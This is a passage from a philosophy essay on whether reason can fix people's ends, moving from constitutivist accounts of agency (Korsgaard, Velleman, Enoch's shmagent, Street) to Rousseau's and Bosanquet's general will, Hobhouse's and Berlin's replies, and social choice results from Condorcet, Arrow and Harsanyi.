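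Reath develops a version of the weaker claim for optional ends, such as learning to bake bread or writing a book. Reason governs how people select these ends but doesn't select the ends themselves. People should be able to say what makes an end appealing, and they should see whether their judgement lasts and check it against the judgements of others. For Reath, good reasons just are the considerations that people treat as reasons in judgements reached this way, so the procedure doesn't detect values that exist independently. Someone who then commits herself to the end has a further reason to pursue it until she changes her mind.

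This requires more than consistency, and the grass-counter might find the last check uncomfortable, because few people will value counting grass as she does. But she could listen carefully to everyone and still go on counting. To fault her, Reath would need to say how much weight other people's verdicts should have, and any rule about that would need its own justification.

### Kant's two obligatory ends

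Kant held that everyone must have two ends: their own perfection, chiefly the development of their rational abilities, and the happiness of others. He left out one's own happiness because people pursue it anyway, and the perfection of others because each person has to set her own ends. Barbara Herman's chapter *Obligatory Ends* reconstructs how the two required ends could follow from having a will.

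Herman starts with a teacher's power to give grades. Only a teacher has this power, and it comes with the standard of grading by merit. A corrupt teacher who gives a high grade for a bribe is misusing her power to grade by merit, and she couldn't give the grade without it. Herman thinks the will is the same kind of power, and its standard is acting for good reasons. People who choose badly are still using it, guided by a partial or distorted idea of what it requires. A teacher can resign, but nobody who acts for a purpose can give up having a will.

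Everyone with a will therefore has the end of willing correctly. Kant's first condition for willing correctly is universality. Roughly, a person's principle must still work for her if others in her position act on it too. A liar's principle fails this condition. People often fail it without noticing, because they take their own case to be special or overlook something about their circumstances. The end of willing correctly thus requires them to take precautions, which give content to the duty of self-perfection. They have to gather information, train their imagination and judgement, learn self-control, and avoid ways of living that make bad reasoning easy.

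It also affects every other end. On Herman's view, wanting something isn't even a weak reason to pursue it. A desire gives people something to reason about, but they can use its object as a premise only if they should or may pursue it, given their obligatory ends. So the grass-counter may count grass if doing so leaves her able to think clearly and attend to other people. If twenty years of counting have dulled her judgement, she has a reason to stop even if she doesn't want a wider life.

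In his best-known argument for making the happiness of others an end, Kant imagines a prosperous man who decides never to help anybody. Kant thinks the man can't will that everyone live this way, because he is bound to need help at some point, and he would be willing away the help he then wanted. A tough-minded man might say he would take that risk. Kantians answer that he can't know which of his ends he will be unable to achieve alone, or count on giving up all of those.

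These ends would rule out Caligula's life, but almost entirely because of the universality requirement. A swindler also needs information, imagination and self-control, so the need for such abilities doesn't favour decent ends over bad ones. The claim that a principle is correctly willed only if others could act on it too is what rules out the swindle. A teacher who denied that grades should reflect merit would have misunderstood her job, but a swindler who rejects universality seems to understand what he is doing. Kantians have to show that he doesn't, and they disagree about how. Korsgaard, for example, thinks the best account of the foundation of Kant's moral law needs elements from two of his arguments.

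### Acting in order to make sense

David Velleman's version is more modest. He holds that people act partly to understand what they are doing. Someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why she came will usually stop until she remembers. Velleman takes this as a clue to what separates actions from mere movements. He thinks people tend to do what makes sense to them and hold back from what doesn't. On his view, a consideration is a reason for an action if it would make the action intelligible to the person, given her feelings, character and history. The pianist who turned down a tour to stay with her quartet could explain the choice by what she had discovered about her love of music.

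This aim doesn't require any particular final end, but it favours lives whose parts a person can explain and counts against ends that she finds baffling in herself. As Phil Clark describes it, Velleman first explains how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality. The support is indirect. People who live together understand themselves and one another more easily if they share ways of doing things, and this favours arrangements that everyone can make sense of.

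One difficulty for the claim that all action aims at self-knowledge is that people often do things that puzzle them, and someone going to the dentist doesn't seem to have that aim. Velleman's earlier work, at least, placed the aim below conscious thought. That makes the claim easier to believe, but harder to see why anyone should respect the aim. Another difficulty is that Caligula may understand himself very well. He wants people to suffer, he knows this, and his actions make sense in light of it.

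### The shmagent

In 2006 Enoch objected to every version of the strategy. Suppose that being an agent requires aiming at self-understanding or, on Korsgaard's account, at self-constitution, which means making oneself into a unified person through one's actions. Enoch imagines someone who hears this and answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent." A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks the aim that is supposed to make someone an agent. She can ask why she should acquire it. If she needs a reason to be an agent, that reason can't come from the nature of agency, just as the rules of chess can't give anyone a reason to take up chess.

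Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity is also an exercise of agency, including stopping one activity and starting another. Second, a chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth her time, but nobody can stop being an agent to consider whether to be one. Even someone contemplating suicide is looking for reasons, and if she decides to go through with it, she has to take the means to that end. There may be beings that are wholly indifferent to reasons, but Ferrero thinks that if one of them uttered the shmagent's speech, it would mean no more than the same words from a trained parrot.

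Enoch suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency under protest, as someone might play chess half-heartedly. Ferrero answers that pretending to act is still acting, whereas pretending to play chess isn't really playing. He accepts that this disarms but does not refute the sceptic.

In 2011 Enoch answered that being unable to stop doing something isn't the same as having a reason to do it. He describes himself as a grudging patriot. He thinks patriotism is unjustified, but the national anthem moves him and he has tried and failed to stop caring how his country's tennis team does. The fact that he cares doesn't show that he should. Enoch also argues that the sceptic's challenge needs an answer even if no one can occupy the sceptic's position. If someone writes a paper arguing that philosophers should write only books, she may be inconsistent, but other people who write papers still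 need to know whether her argument is good.

The patriot is an imperfect comparison, because he can criticise his patriotism from the rest of his outlook, while someone who rejected agency as a whole would have no outlook left to criticise it from. But Enoch is right that when an agent asks a question, showing that only agents can ask it doesn't answer it. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists needn't answer it, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a woman can owe her staff their wages even if she had no good reason to start a business. A critic will say that she owes the wages because her staff did the work, not because employers by definition pay their staff.

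I think Ferrero wins the argument about whether anyone can opt out, but what he shows to be inescapable is very thin. It is the capacity to guide one's conduct by reasons, and to ask for them and give them. Caligula has this capacity, and would happily explain his reasons over dinner. Ferrero says openly that he isn't trying to derive any substantive norms, and he allows that the idea of a shmagent might still cause trouble for a particular theory of what agency involves. If Kantians build a commitment to the happiness of others into agency, it becomes easy to imagine someone who plans, deliberates and argues without having that commitment. She would be a shmagent in their sense and could still take part in the discussion. (Paakkunainen also observes that even pursuing Velleman's self-understanding needn't amount to a moral life.)

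### Street's alternative

Sharon Street, who defended a version of the man who ignores Tuesdays, agrees with constitutivists that some standards come with valuing itself. Suppose a woman says she must be in Rome tonight, knows that the only flight leaves at six, and sees no reason to catch it. Street would say that she doesn't really value being in Rome. But Street thinks these standards are too thin to produce any final ends by themselves, so the ends have to come from the particular values a person already has. On Street's view, something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other values.

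So agents who start with different values may rightly end up with different ends. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. But she thinks this shocks readers partly because they picture an ordinary cruel man, whose cruelty would conflict with many of his other values.

Street also answers Korsgaard's search for something that makes all of a person's ends worth pursuing. A person can question any of her values in the light of the others. But if she sets them all aside at once and asks whether they are correct, nothing is left to settle the question, just as when someone asks whether a village is further away without saying from where. For the same reason, Kate couldn't question all her ends together. Street therefore sees no need for a final value, such as the capacity to choose, on which all the others rest.

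Street's view resembles Williams's account of internal reasons, but it starts from what people judge valuable rather than from everything that motivates them. It also partly answers Carlsmith's worry about who chooses the procedure for idealising a person, because the tests come from the person's values and from what valuing involves. But these tests may not be enough to give an answer. If Marta values both learning and her closeness to her sisters, and her other values give her no reason to rank one above the other, Street's standard doesn't determine whether she should go to the evening class.

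I find Street's position more credible than Korsgaard's or Kant's, mainly because theirs both depend on a step that a clear-headed agent could refuse. But Street's position adds little for a Humean who already accepts coherence as a norm.

### Whether agents are unified

Korsgaard and Street both treat a person as having one standpoint from which she judges and acts. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, doubts that people are like this. His example of the usual view is Michael Bratman's, which explains self-government through policies about what to count as a reason. A hiring committee might decide that a candidate's field matters a great deal and her current rank not at all. Similarly, a person can decide to give her own resentment no weight. Such policies last for years and connect her decisions over time, so she governs herself when she acts on them.

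Millgram objects that human beings are "serial hyperspecializers", who adapt themselves closely to one way of life and later to another. A competitive swimmer, for example, might live for hundredths of a second and then become a hospice nurse, for whom hurrying is a fault. If she kept the swimmer's policies about what counts as a reason, she would be a terrible nurse. Millgram thinks a normal life is divided into segments and that this isn't a defect, whereas philosophers usually contrast unified agents with fragmented ones, whose lives are falling apart. He adds that on the usual picture a person who is wrong "all the way down" about what matters can't properly face up to it by deciding to live differently, because she would have to decide using the mistaken policies.

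He also raises a problem about commitment. A person's values often leave several options open, so she adopts a policy because she needs one, but it may not feel like hers. Some universities have honour codes that require teachers to act as if no student ever cheats, and a teacher can follow such a code fully without believing it. Korsgaard's claim that willing an end makes it good faces the same problem. Kate might commit herself to surgery because she has to choose something, and go through medical school the way the teacher follows the code.

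Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, responds to such doubts by comparing agency to art. People have never agreed on what art is, and Walden thinks agency is contested in the same way. He concedes that this undermines traditional constitutivism, but thinks a different version could survive.

Segmented lives also make Street's view harder to apply. Like the woman deciding whether to have a child, the swimmer may reach opposite conclusions depending on whether she judges by her present values or by the ones she would acquire as a nurse. If she has no larger standpoint that includes both, Street's theory gives her no way to choose between the two conclusions.

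## A society's actual will and its rational will

A person may struggle to find one standpoint from which to judge her whole life. Finding one for a society is even harder, since its members want different things. Yet people often say that a country has lost its way or voted against its own interests.

In 483 BC the Athenians had a surplus from their silver mines, which they usually shared out among the citizens. The politician Themistocles persuaded the assembly to spend it on warships instead, and three years later the ships helped defeat the Persian navy at Salamis. Bernard Bosanquet, in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899), imagines that the assembly had refused because each citizen preferred his share of the money. Athens's actual will would then have been to divide the silver. Its rational will, if it had one, would have been to build the fleet, because that is what the Athenians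 would have wanted if their ends had met some standard of reason. Philosophers disagree about whether a society has a rational will at all, and about what anyone may do when it conflicts with the actual one.

### Rousseau's general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau wanted to know how people who depend on one another can still be free. *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will* (Hatch, 2024) explains that anyone who needs other people's cooperation seems to be subject to their wills. Rousseau's solution in *The Social Contract* (1762) is for everyone to be subject only to a will that each of them shares, which he calls the general will. It aims at the common interest, and he contrasts it with the will of all, which is just the sum of what people want for themselves.

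Counting votes doesn't tell the two apart. If every Athenian voted for his share of the silver, the vote would be unanimous and would still express only the will of all. Everybody would get what he wanted, but Bosanquet argues that the voters would merely have happened to agree on one point. He compares their agreement to an owner's name written in all the books of a library, which is common to the books but reveals nothing about them. The Athenians would have no shared purpose to guide them on the next question, such as what to do when the Persians invaded.

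Christopher Bertram, in *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will* (2012), distinguishes two conceptions of the general will in Rousseau's work. On the democratic conception, the general will is whatever the citizens decide when they make laws together. On the transcendent conception, it is a fact about their society, which their decisions may fail to match. Rousseau's text supports both. He writes that the general will is declared by counting votes, and that a citizen who loses a vote was mistaken about what the general will was. But he adds that this holds only while the majority still has the characteristics of the general will.

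Neither conception works well alone. Rousseau places conditions on a proper vote, which *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) lists: every citizen has a voice, the motion concerns everyone, and the law applies to everyone. If no vote that meets these conditions can be wrong, then, as the political philosopher Leo Strauss complained, cannibalism is as just as its opposite. But if the general will is a fact that votes can miss, a wise ruler might discover it more reliably, and it is unclear why citizens should vote at all. Rousseau came close to saying this in 1755, when he wrote that leaders need only be just to be sure of following the general will. *The Social Contract* drops the idea and contains no procedure for checking an assembly's decision against an outside standard.

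The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* suggests a way to reconcile the two conceptions. Under the right conditions, citizens may converge on laws that serve their common interest. In a small country of farmers with similar plots, a farmer who asks how a land tax would affect him learns roughly how it would affect everyone. This reasoning fails where some people are rich and others poor, or where people live very differently. Rousseau may therefore have to deny that any modern state is legitimate.

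Hatch thinks that both the vote and the common good belong to the general will, because a will requires both an idea of what is good and a way of reaching decisions guided by it. On this view, citizens share the capacity to make such decisions in the way that the justices of a supreme court share the ability to decide cases. No justice can decide a case without the others, whereas two people who can whistle can each do it alone. If this is right, someone who knew exactly what was good for Athens and acted on it would still not be exercising the will of the Athenians. Rousseau similarly wrote that "power may well be transferred, but not will".

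Rousseau notoriously said that a citizen compelled by the others to obey the general will is "forced to be free". Part of what he meant is sensible, since a law that binds everyone protects each person from being at another's mercy, as a serf is at his lord's. But Rousseau also claimed that outvoted citizens obey their own will, because they share the general will and the vote has shown them what it really was. That is hard to accept, because an Athenian who voted for the ships and lost would have learned what the others wanted, but would have had little reason to think he was wrong about what was good for the city.

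It is also unclear how a people could begin to have a general will. Rousseau thought that good laws produce good citizens, but also that only good citizens will vote for good laws. He therefore brought in a legislator, a founder who wins people over by means other than reasons they can understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this only moves the problem back a step, because somebody must have formed the legislator. Themistocles behaved a little like such a figure. According to Plutarch, he won the Athenians' votes for the fleet by appealing to their hatred of the nearby island of Aegina, and hardly mentioned the Persians, who seemed far away. Since the citizens didn't vote for the fleet for the reason that made it a wise choice, it seems odd to say that they discovered their own will by doing so.

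### Bosanquet's real will

Bosanquet admired the idea of a general will but thought that Rousseau had looked for it in the wrong place. Rousseau distrusted representatives, long debates and associations within the state, and wanted each citizen to judge for himself. Bosanquet replied that this method would produce the will of all, because it separates people from the organised life through which they pursue anything in common. He looked for the general will in that organised life, and argued roughly as follows:

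1. Nothing a person wants at one moment includes everything she wants. Even the life she means to lead is never wholly before her mind when she acts.
2. To state fully what she wants, we have to correct what she wants now by what she wants at other times.
3. We can't do this without also making her wants fit with what other people want, after correcting their wants in the same way.
4. Every correction follows from wishes she actually has, although she might not recognise the result. The result is her real will.
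5. Each person's real will has been through the same process and fits with everyone else's. It is therefore also a will for the common good, which is what Rousseau meant by the general will.
6. Nobody could work all this out in her head. But communities have always adjusted their members' wants to one another, through trial and error and occasionally through the insight of a great mind. Their habits and institutions are "the standing interpretation of all the private wills" and express those wills more completely than anyone's thoughts at a given moment.

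Suppose a baker wants her flour delivered at four in the morning. On her days off she wants to sleep, but the butcher next door gets his deliveries at the same hour, and the neighbours want to sleep every night. A town rule against lorries before six annoys her on workdays, but it fits better with what she and everybody else want over the year. Bosanquet would say that the rule expresses her will better than her annoyance does.

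Bosanquet found some support in John Stuart Mill, who was unsympathetic to this kind of theory. Mill thought the state should refuse to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Bosanquet took Mill's reason to be that human beings by nature exercise a will, so a decision to give up one's liberty contradicts itself. If that was Mill's reason, then even he accepted that a man may sign something he does not really will.

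The first two steps are plausible, and they resemble what anyone does when she thinks over her plans for the year. The third is harder to accept. The baker has to take her neighbours into account, but she could do so by paying them to put up with the noise or by bribing the mayor. She would then be adjusting her behaviour to what they want without caring whether they get it. Bosanquet replies that what a person aims at always goes beyond her momentary self, and that thought and language connect her to other people just as they connect her to her own past and future. This may show that people can share a good, but it doesn't show that each of them already wants what is good for all.

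The sixth step has two further problems. First, there are usually several ways to make wants fit together. The town could ban early lorries, buy quieter ones or move the bakers to the edge of town, and the residents' wishes may not favour one of these over the others. Second, the rule a town actually has often depends on who was powerful when the council made it.

Institutions also shape the wants they are supposed to interpret. Marta's parents took her out of school to work in a laundry, and she stopped wanting to learn. If this is the custom in her village, it now suits the women who grew up under it, so institutions and wants there are largely in harmony. Bosanquet accepts that every set of institutions expresses what people want incompletely, but he also needs a way to tell an incomplete expression from a distorted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Bosanquet* describes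 his general theory of value, which holds that things have value to the extent that they are fully organised and their parts support one another, whether or not anybody desires them. A society built on serfdom could come close to passing that test if its serfs had given up hoping for anything else.

Some of Bosanquet's readers have explained the general will in less mysterious terms. Sweet (1995), in *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State*, compares an army with the crowd at a county fair. Soldiers can carry out complicated manoeuvres because each has absorbed the same ideas about rank and purpose, whereas the people at the fair are merely in the same place. Stern (2014), in *On Bernard Bosanquet's "The Reality of the General Will"*, adds that people can hold a shared idea without agreeing about everything. A student and a businessperson may disagree about a social question because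 they see the same society from different positions in it. A voter who knows little beyond her own trade can therefore still contribute to a common judgement. This is a reasonable account of how a society holds together, but the shared ideas may be bad ones, as they are in an army fighting an unjust war.

### Hobhouse's reply

The sociologist L. T. Hobhouse was making notes on Hegel, Bosanquet's main German influence, when bombers raided London in 1917. He wrote that he had just seen the result of a false and wicked doctrine whose foundations lay in the book in front of him. The arguments in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (Hobhouse, 1918) don't depend on this claim, which few people would now accept.

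Hobhouse mainly objects to Bosanquet's fourth step, which treats a person as willing everything that her wishes imply. He answers that a person who is shown an unforeseen consequence of her choice may recoil from it. An act whose consequences she can see is a different act from the one she chose, and choosing it takes a different will. The baker may sincerely want both early flour and quiet nights, then learn that she can't have both. She will have to decide between them, but that doesn't mean she had already decided.

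Hobhouse imagines explaining to an ordinary man, John Jones, the life that his real will requires. Jones complains that it leaves no room for his passions, his appetites or his wish to get the better of other people. When he hears that these desires conflict, he replies, "Consistency be hanged!" He would rather have his life in parts and make each part as good as he can. An argument won't move him, because his feelings would have to change. Hobhouse believes that people can change in this way, and that it would often be good if they did. But Jones would have to become a different man, with a different will from the one he has now.

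Bosanquet tends to contrast the real will with passing moods and trivial aims. Hobhouse thinks this is a mistake, because the desires that conflict with a harmonious will may be a person's deepest ones. A man's love for someone may be fundamental to who he is and still wreck his family or his public work, and a person's conscience can set him against everyone around him. Hobhouse says Bosanquet should have called the harmonious will "ideal" instead of "real".

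Hobhouse also denies that people whose wills agree share a single will. A father whose child has toothache feels pity or worry, but he doesn't feel the toothache. The difference matters when some people use force on others. A man who makes himself give up drink feels both the craving and the effort, but legislators who ban drink may feel neither, so they can easily misjudge what they are asking. For the same reason, Hobhouse expects punishments to be milder in a democracy where lawmakers are equally exposed to the penalties. The danger of misjudgment would not arise if society were simply a larger self disciplining its own impulses.

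His political objection follows from these points. If Jones's real will is for a certain kind of life, then officials who force him to live that way aren't interfering with his will, and they may in principle force anything on him. Yet Bosanquet himself says people wouldn't recognise their real will if they saw it, so the officials can't know what it is either.

Hobhouse thinks that the state may sometimes be right to ban drink or conscript soldiers, and that people normally have a duty to obey even laws they believe are wrong, because a society whose members ignored its decisions would fall apart. But it mocks a reluctant conscript to tell him that he is free because society's decision is his own. In Hobhouse's view, a free citizen can demand that the others hear his opinion and take it into account, but not that the common decision match it.

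### Berlin, and two defences of Bosanquet

Isaiah Berlin made the best-known version of this criticism in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He begins with a harmless idea, that people want to be their own masters. Someone who struggles with her cravings may come to think of her reason as her true or higher self, which should control them. The danger comes when people identify the higher self with something larger than the individual, such as a nation, a class or a church. Its leaders can then ignore what their followers say they want and bully them in the name of what they "really" want.

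Berlin allows that it can be right to coerce people for their own good, for example to protect public health. He objects to the further claim that they are not being coerced at all, because their real selves have chosen it, and calls this a "monstrous impersonation". A public health officer who says "you don't want this vaccine, but there is an epidemic and you must have it" at least admits that he is coercing people.

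Sweet argues that Bosanquet was a liberal. Bosanquet supported representative government and votes for all, and he thought that a state defeats its own purpose when it uses force to obstruct its citizens' liberty. He also thought the state can't enforce morality, because it can't make a person act from a moral motive. So someone can believe in a real will without becoming a tyrant. But Bosanquet's theory gives citizens less protection than his politics did. By liberty he meant being the best we have it in us to be, so a government that felt sure what was best in John Jones could claim to respect his liberty while ignoring everything he said.

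Dimova-Cookson, in *Welfarist and Moral Justifications of the Strong State*, defends the theory itself. She thinks Hobhouse makes the change in John Jones sound like a religious rebirth, when Bosanquet had in mind a change most people manage, from doing their duty because they fear punishment to doing it because they think it is good. She also points out that Hobhouse can't easily dismiss this kind of growth, because he argued elsewhere that liberty rests on personal growth and used that idea to justify a right to work and a living wage. The general will can also change, since people's convictions about the common good can change what their society regards as right. She admits that Bosanquet's view gives no moral justification to people who choose, as a matter of principle, to live in ways that conflict with the common good.

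Dimova-Cookson is right that the change needn't be a miracle. A driver who used to slow down only for speed cameras may come to slow down because children live on the street. But while he cared only about the cameras, the fines he paid went against his will. His later gratitude might help justify the fines, but it can't mean that he chose them. Hobhouse can also support people's growth without assuming that they already will its result. Schooling and decent wages give John Jones more lives to choose from, and he can still make a choice that Bosanquet would call unreal.

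### Railton's social rationality

A critic can say that a society has gone wrong without claiming that its members secretly want something else. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton extends his account of a person's good to whole societies. An arrangement is socially rational, roughly, if people would approve of it when they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. A person's interests here are what a better-informed version of her would want for her. Railton doesn't need a group mind, and he doesn't assume that existing institutions come close to this standard. Someone could use it to conclude that Marta's village treats its girls badly, even if nobody there objects.

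A person could reflect on the requirement to count everyone equally and still not accept it. The coherent Caligula would know what equal treatment requires and have no interest in providing it. Railton accepts that an individual may lack a reason to do what is socially rational. He offers social rationality as an account of what people are talking about when they discuss right and wrong.

Railton also makes the empirical claim that a society's departures from social rationality can help explain what happens to it. Similarly, a builder might explain a roof's collapse by saying that the rafters were too thin for the snow in that region, which compares the roof with what it should have been. When a society heavily discounts the interests of some group, it creates a potential for discontent. This may lead to open revolt, or more quietly to low morale and a growing reliance on repression. Railton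 thinks that over long periods this pressure tends to make societies take account of more people's interests.

The claim is attractive because it would give people some evidence about their society's mistakes that didn't depend on a philosopher's opinion, but it is difficult to test. Railton allows that a badly treated group may stay quiet because its members don't know their own interests, can't organise or are afraid. These explanations are all sensible, but if revolt counts in favour of the claim and silence never counts against it, no evidence could refute it.

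To avoid this, researchers would have to identify the departures before looking for the discontent. They could estimate how far the rules about land, schooling and the courts in many societies discount the informed interests of some group. They could then check whether people strike, desert or emigrate more where the discounting is worse, comparing societies with similar wealth and levels of repression. For a sharper test, they could look for groups whose treatment stayed the same while they became better informed or better able to organise. Their discontent should grow if Railton is right, but not if people only resent losing what they are used to.

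Even good results of this kind would not settle whose discontent matters. In 1861 eleven American states went to war largely because their leaders feared for the future of slavery. Those leaders were discontented because they expected their society to count more people's interests. Groups that can't make trouble may also suffer without causing any instability, as people not yet born certainly do. The long-term trend that Railton describes might therefore reflect who has gained bargaining power, in which case it would be poor evidence for a standard that counts everyone equally.

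The best evidence against that suspicion would come from societies that improved their treatment of people too weak to threaten anybody. Laws against child labour are a possible example, although adult workers who wanted less competition also campaigned for them. Railton's claim seems plausible for large groups that can organise, but much less plausible for small or powerless groups, whose interests a society is most likely to overlook.

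### Being right and having authority

Suppose again that Themistocles lost the vote, but was right that Athens would fall without a fleet. Even if the Athenians would have wanted the ships had they understood the danger, that alone would not entitle him to seize the silver and build them. He would also need the principle that a person who knows what others would want on reflection may act for them without their agreement. Hardly anyone accepts that principle in private life. A woman who is certain, and correct, that her friend would be happier in another job may tell him so, but she may not resign on his behalf.

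Hatch's reading of Rousseau explains why the same is true of a people. If only the citizens together can exercise their will, Themistocles could do what the general will required and still be acting on his own will alone. A Humean who finds the general will obscure can reach much the same conclusion from Hobhouse's remarks about force. The Athenians would have lost the money and rowed the ships, so they had a claim to be heard.

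Themistocles' opponents also thought they were right, and if he could have proved them wrong to everyone's satisfaction, he would have won the vote. If a rule lets whoever is right overrule the assembly, in practice anyone who feels sure enough will use it.

It is still sometimes legitimate to overrule people. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient, and a court may strike down a law that a large majority supports. Both need good judgement, but that isn't what gives them their authority. The surgeon acts because the patient can't, and has to answer to her when she wakes. The judges rely on a constitution that other people can read and amend. A passer-by who knew as much as the surgeon, or a law professor who knew more than the judges, would not have the same powers.

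The case is different when a society's mistake is what it does to some of its members. If a majority votes to keep slaves, the slaves may resist and other people may help them. What slavery does to the slaves justifies this, so they don't need Bosanquet's theory or have to show that the slave owners really want abolition deep down. People who use force justifiably can give the actual justification, and nobody should be able to excuse unjustified force by telling the victims that they chose it.

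A society's ends can be mistaken, though fear of such excuses leads some people to deny it. A person can think a decision is wrong and still abide by it. An Athenian who had voted for the fleet and lost could have believed that his city was making a terrible mistake, accepted his share of the silver, and proposed the ships again at the next assembly.

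## Forming a social will by voting and deliberation

An Athenian who proposes the ships again at the next assembly relies on a procedure that turns many people's opinions into one decision. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that an assembly's preferences can be inconsistent even when every citizen has thought the matter through and has consistent preferences.

### Consistent voters, inconsistent groups

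Suppose three Athenians have to choose between building ships, building a harbour wall and sharing out the silver. They rank the options, from best to worst, as follows:

- The rower: ships, wall, shares
- The mason: wall, shares, ships
- The farmer: shares, ships, wall

The rower, the mason and the farmer vote on two options at a time. Ships beat the wall because the rower and the farmer prefer them. The wall beats shares with the votes of the rower and the mason. But shares beat ships with the votes of the mason and the farmer, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. A seller could therefore run a money pump on the three if they decided by majority, though he couldn't run one on any of them alone.

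A chairman could stop the voting after two rounds and declare a winner, but the winner would be whichever option entered last. If the first vote is between ships and the wall, ships win and then lose to shares. If it is between the wall and shares, the wall wins and then loses to ships. So if Themistocles controls the agenda, he can get his fleet without changing anyone's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the economist Charles Plott required the outcome of a collective choice not to depend on the route taken to it.

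Groups can also be inconsistent in their judgements. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this in courts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes damages, and all of them accept that he does if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broke it? | Owes damages? |
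|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities hold that the contract was valid, that the builder broke it, and that he owes nothing. If the court votes on the two reasons and lets the verdict follow, he pays even though two of the three judges think he shouldn't. If it votes only on the verdict, it can't give him reasons for it that a majority accepts. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem affects not just majority voting but any procedure that treats all voters alike, accepts any consistent set of judgements from each of them, and decides every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

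The dilemma helps explain Bosanquet's idea that a group can have a view that differs from its members' views. A court that votes on its reasons may reach a verdict that most of its members reject. But the difference comes from the procedure the judges chose, and it doesn't show that Judge 2 really wanted the builder to pay.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had found a fault in one voting rule, and for a long time people hoped that another would do better. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow approached the problem from the other end. He listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. A rule, in his sense, takes everybody's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the society. In their modern form the conditions are:

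- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever consistent rankings people have.
- Social ordering: its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences the society always adopts, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

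Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails the second condition. The Borda count, another popular rule, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. It always produces a ranking, but it fails the last condition. With the rankings above, ships, wall and shares get three points each. Suppose the rower then moves the wall to the top of his list, the mason changes his ranking to shares, ships, wall, and the farmer changes his to wall, shares, ships. The wall now gets four points, shares three and ships two. Shares rank above ships, although nobody has changed his mind about which of those two is better.

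The political scientist William Riker went too far in concluding that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent, because each of Arrow's conditions is open to question. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had applied a standard for individual choice to societies. A society isn't a person, and perhaps it only needs a fair way to decide what to do next. But if a society has no stable ranking of its options, it is hard to see what its rational will could be, so Buchanan's reply helps Hobhouse more than Bosanquet.

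The first condition is also stronger than many real decisions require. Suppose the Athenians must decide how much of the silver to spend on defence: all, half or none. If each citizen has a favourite amount and likes the others less the further they are from it, majority voting can't produce a circle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. Such preferences are called single-peaked. List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported in 2013 that people's preferences came closer to being single-peaked after organised discussion, mainly on issues that had received little public attention. So discussion may make a coherent majority more likely even when it doesn't produce agreement.

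Arrow also let the rule use only people's rankings. If the mason slightly prefers the wall to a share of the silver while the farmer desperately needs the silver, the rule can't take that difference into account. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

### Adding up utilities

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, published a theorem in 1955 that seems to lead back to such sums. He assumed that

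1. each person's preferences among prospects meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that a utility function $u_i$ represents them;
2. the society's preferences meet the same axioms;
3. if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the society.

It follows that a weighted sum of the individual utilities represents the society's preferences:

$$W(x) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i(x)$$

If the society must also prefer whatever everybody prefers, suitable weights can all be positive or zero, with at least one above zero.

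Suppose the three Athenians have these utilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Ships | Wall | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rower | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mason | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Farmer | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the totals are 1.2 for ships, 1.5 for the wall and 1.9 for shares. This ranking has no circle, and the society should share out the silver. If the rower's utilities count double, perhaps because he is the one who will have to fight, the totals are 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9, and the society should build ships. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Since each person's utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit, even "equal weights" has no meaning until someone has decided how to compare the rower's scale with the farmer's. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes.

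Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that the second assumption can conflict with fairness. If two patients have equal claims to the only available kidney, a society might be indifferent about which of them gets it. The independence axiom then implies that the society must also be indifferent between giving the kidney to the first patient outright and tossing a coin, though most people would say that the coin is fairer.

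Harsanyi also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Two men may both prefer fighting a duel to going home because each is sure that he will win. Their unanimous preference gives others little reason to think the duel is a good idea. The Athenians disagreed about how likely the Persians were to invade, and their preferences about the fleet depended on those estimates.

### Which preferences count

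The formula includes Caligula's pleasure in the sum. If he enjoys other people's suffering enough, or if there are enough people like him, that pleasure could outweigh the pain of his victims. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), Harsanyi tried to prevent this by correcting people's preferences in two ways before adding them up. He replaced their actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable frame of mind. He then left out antisocial preferences, including those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

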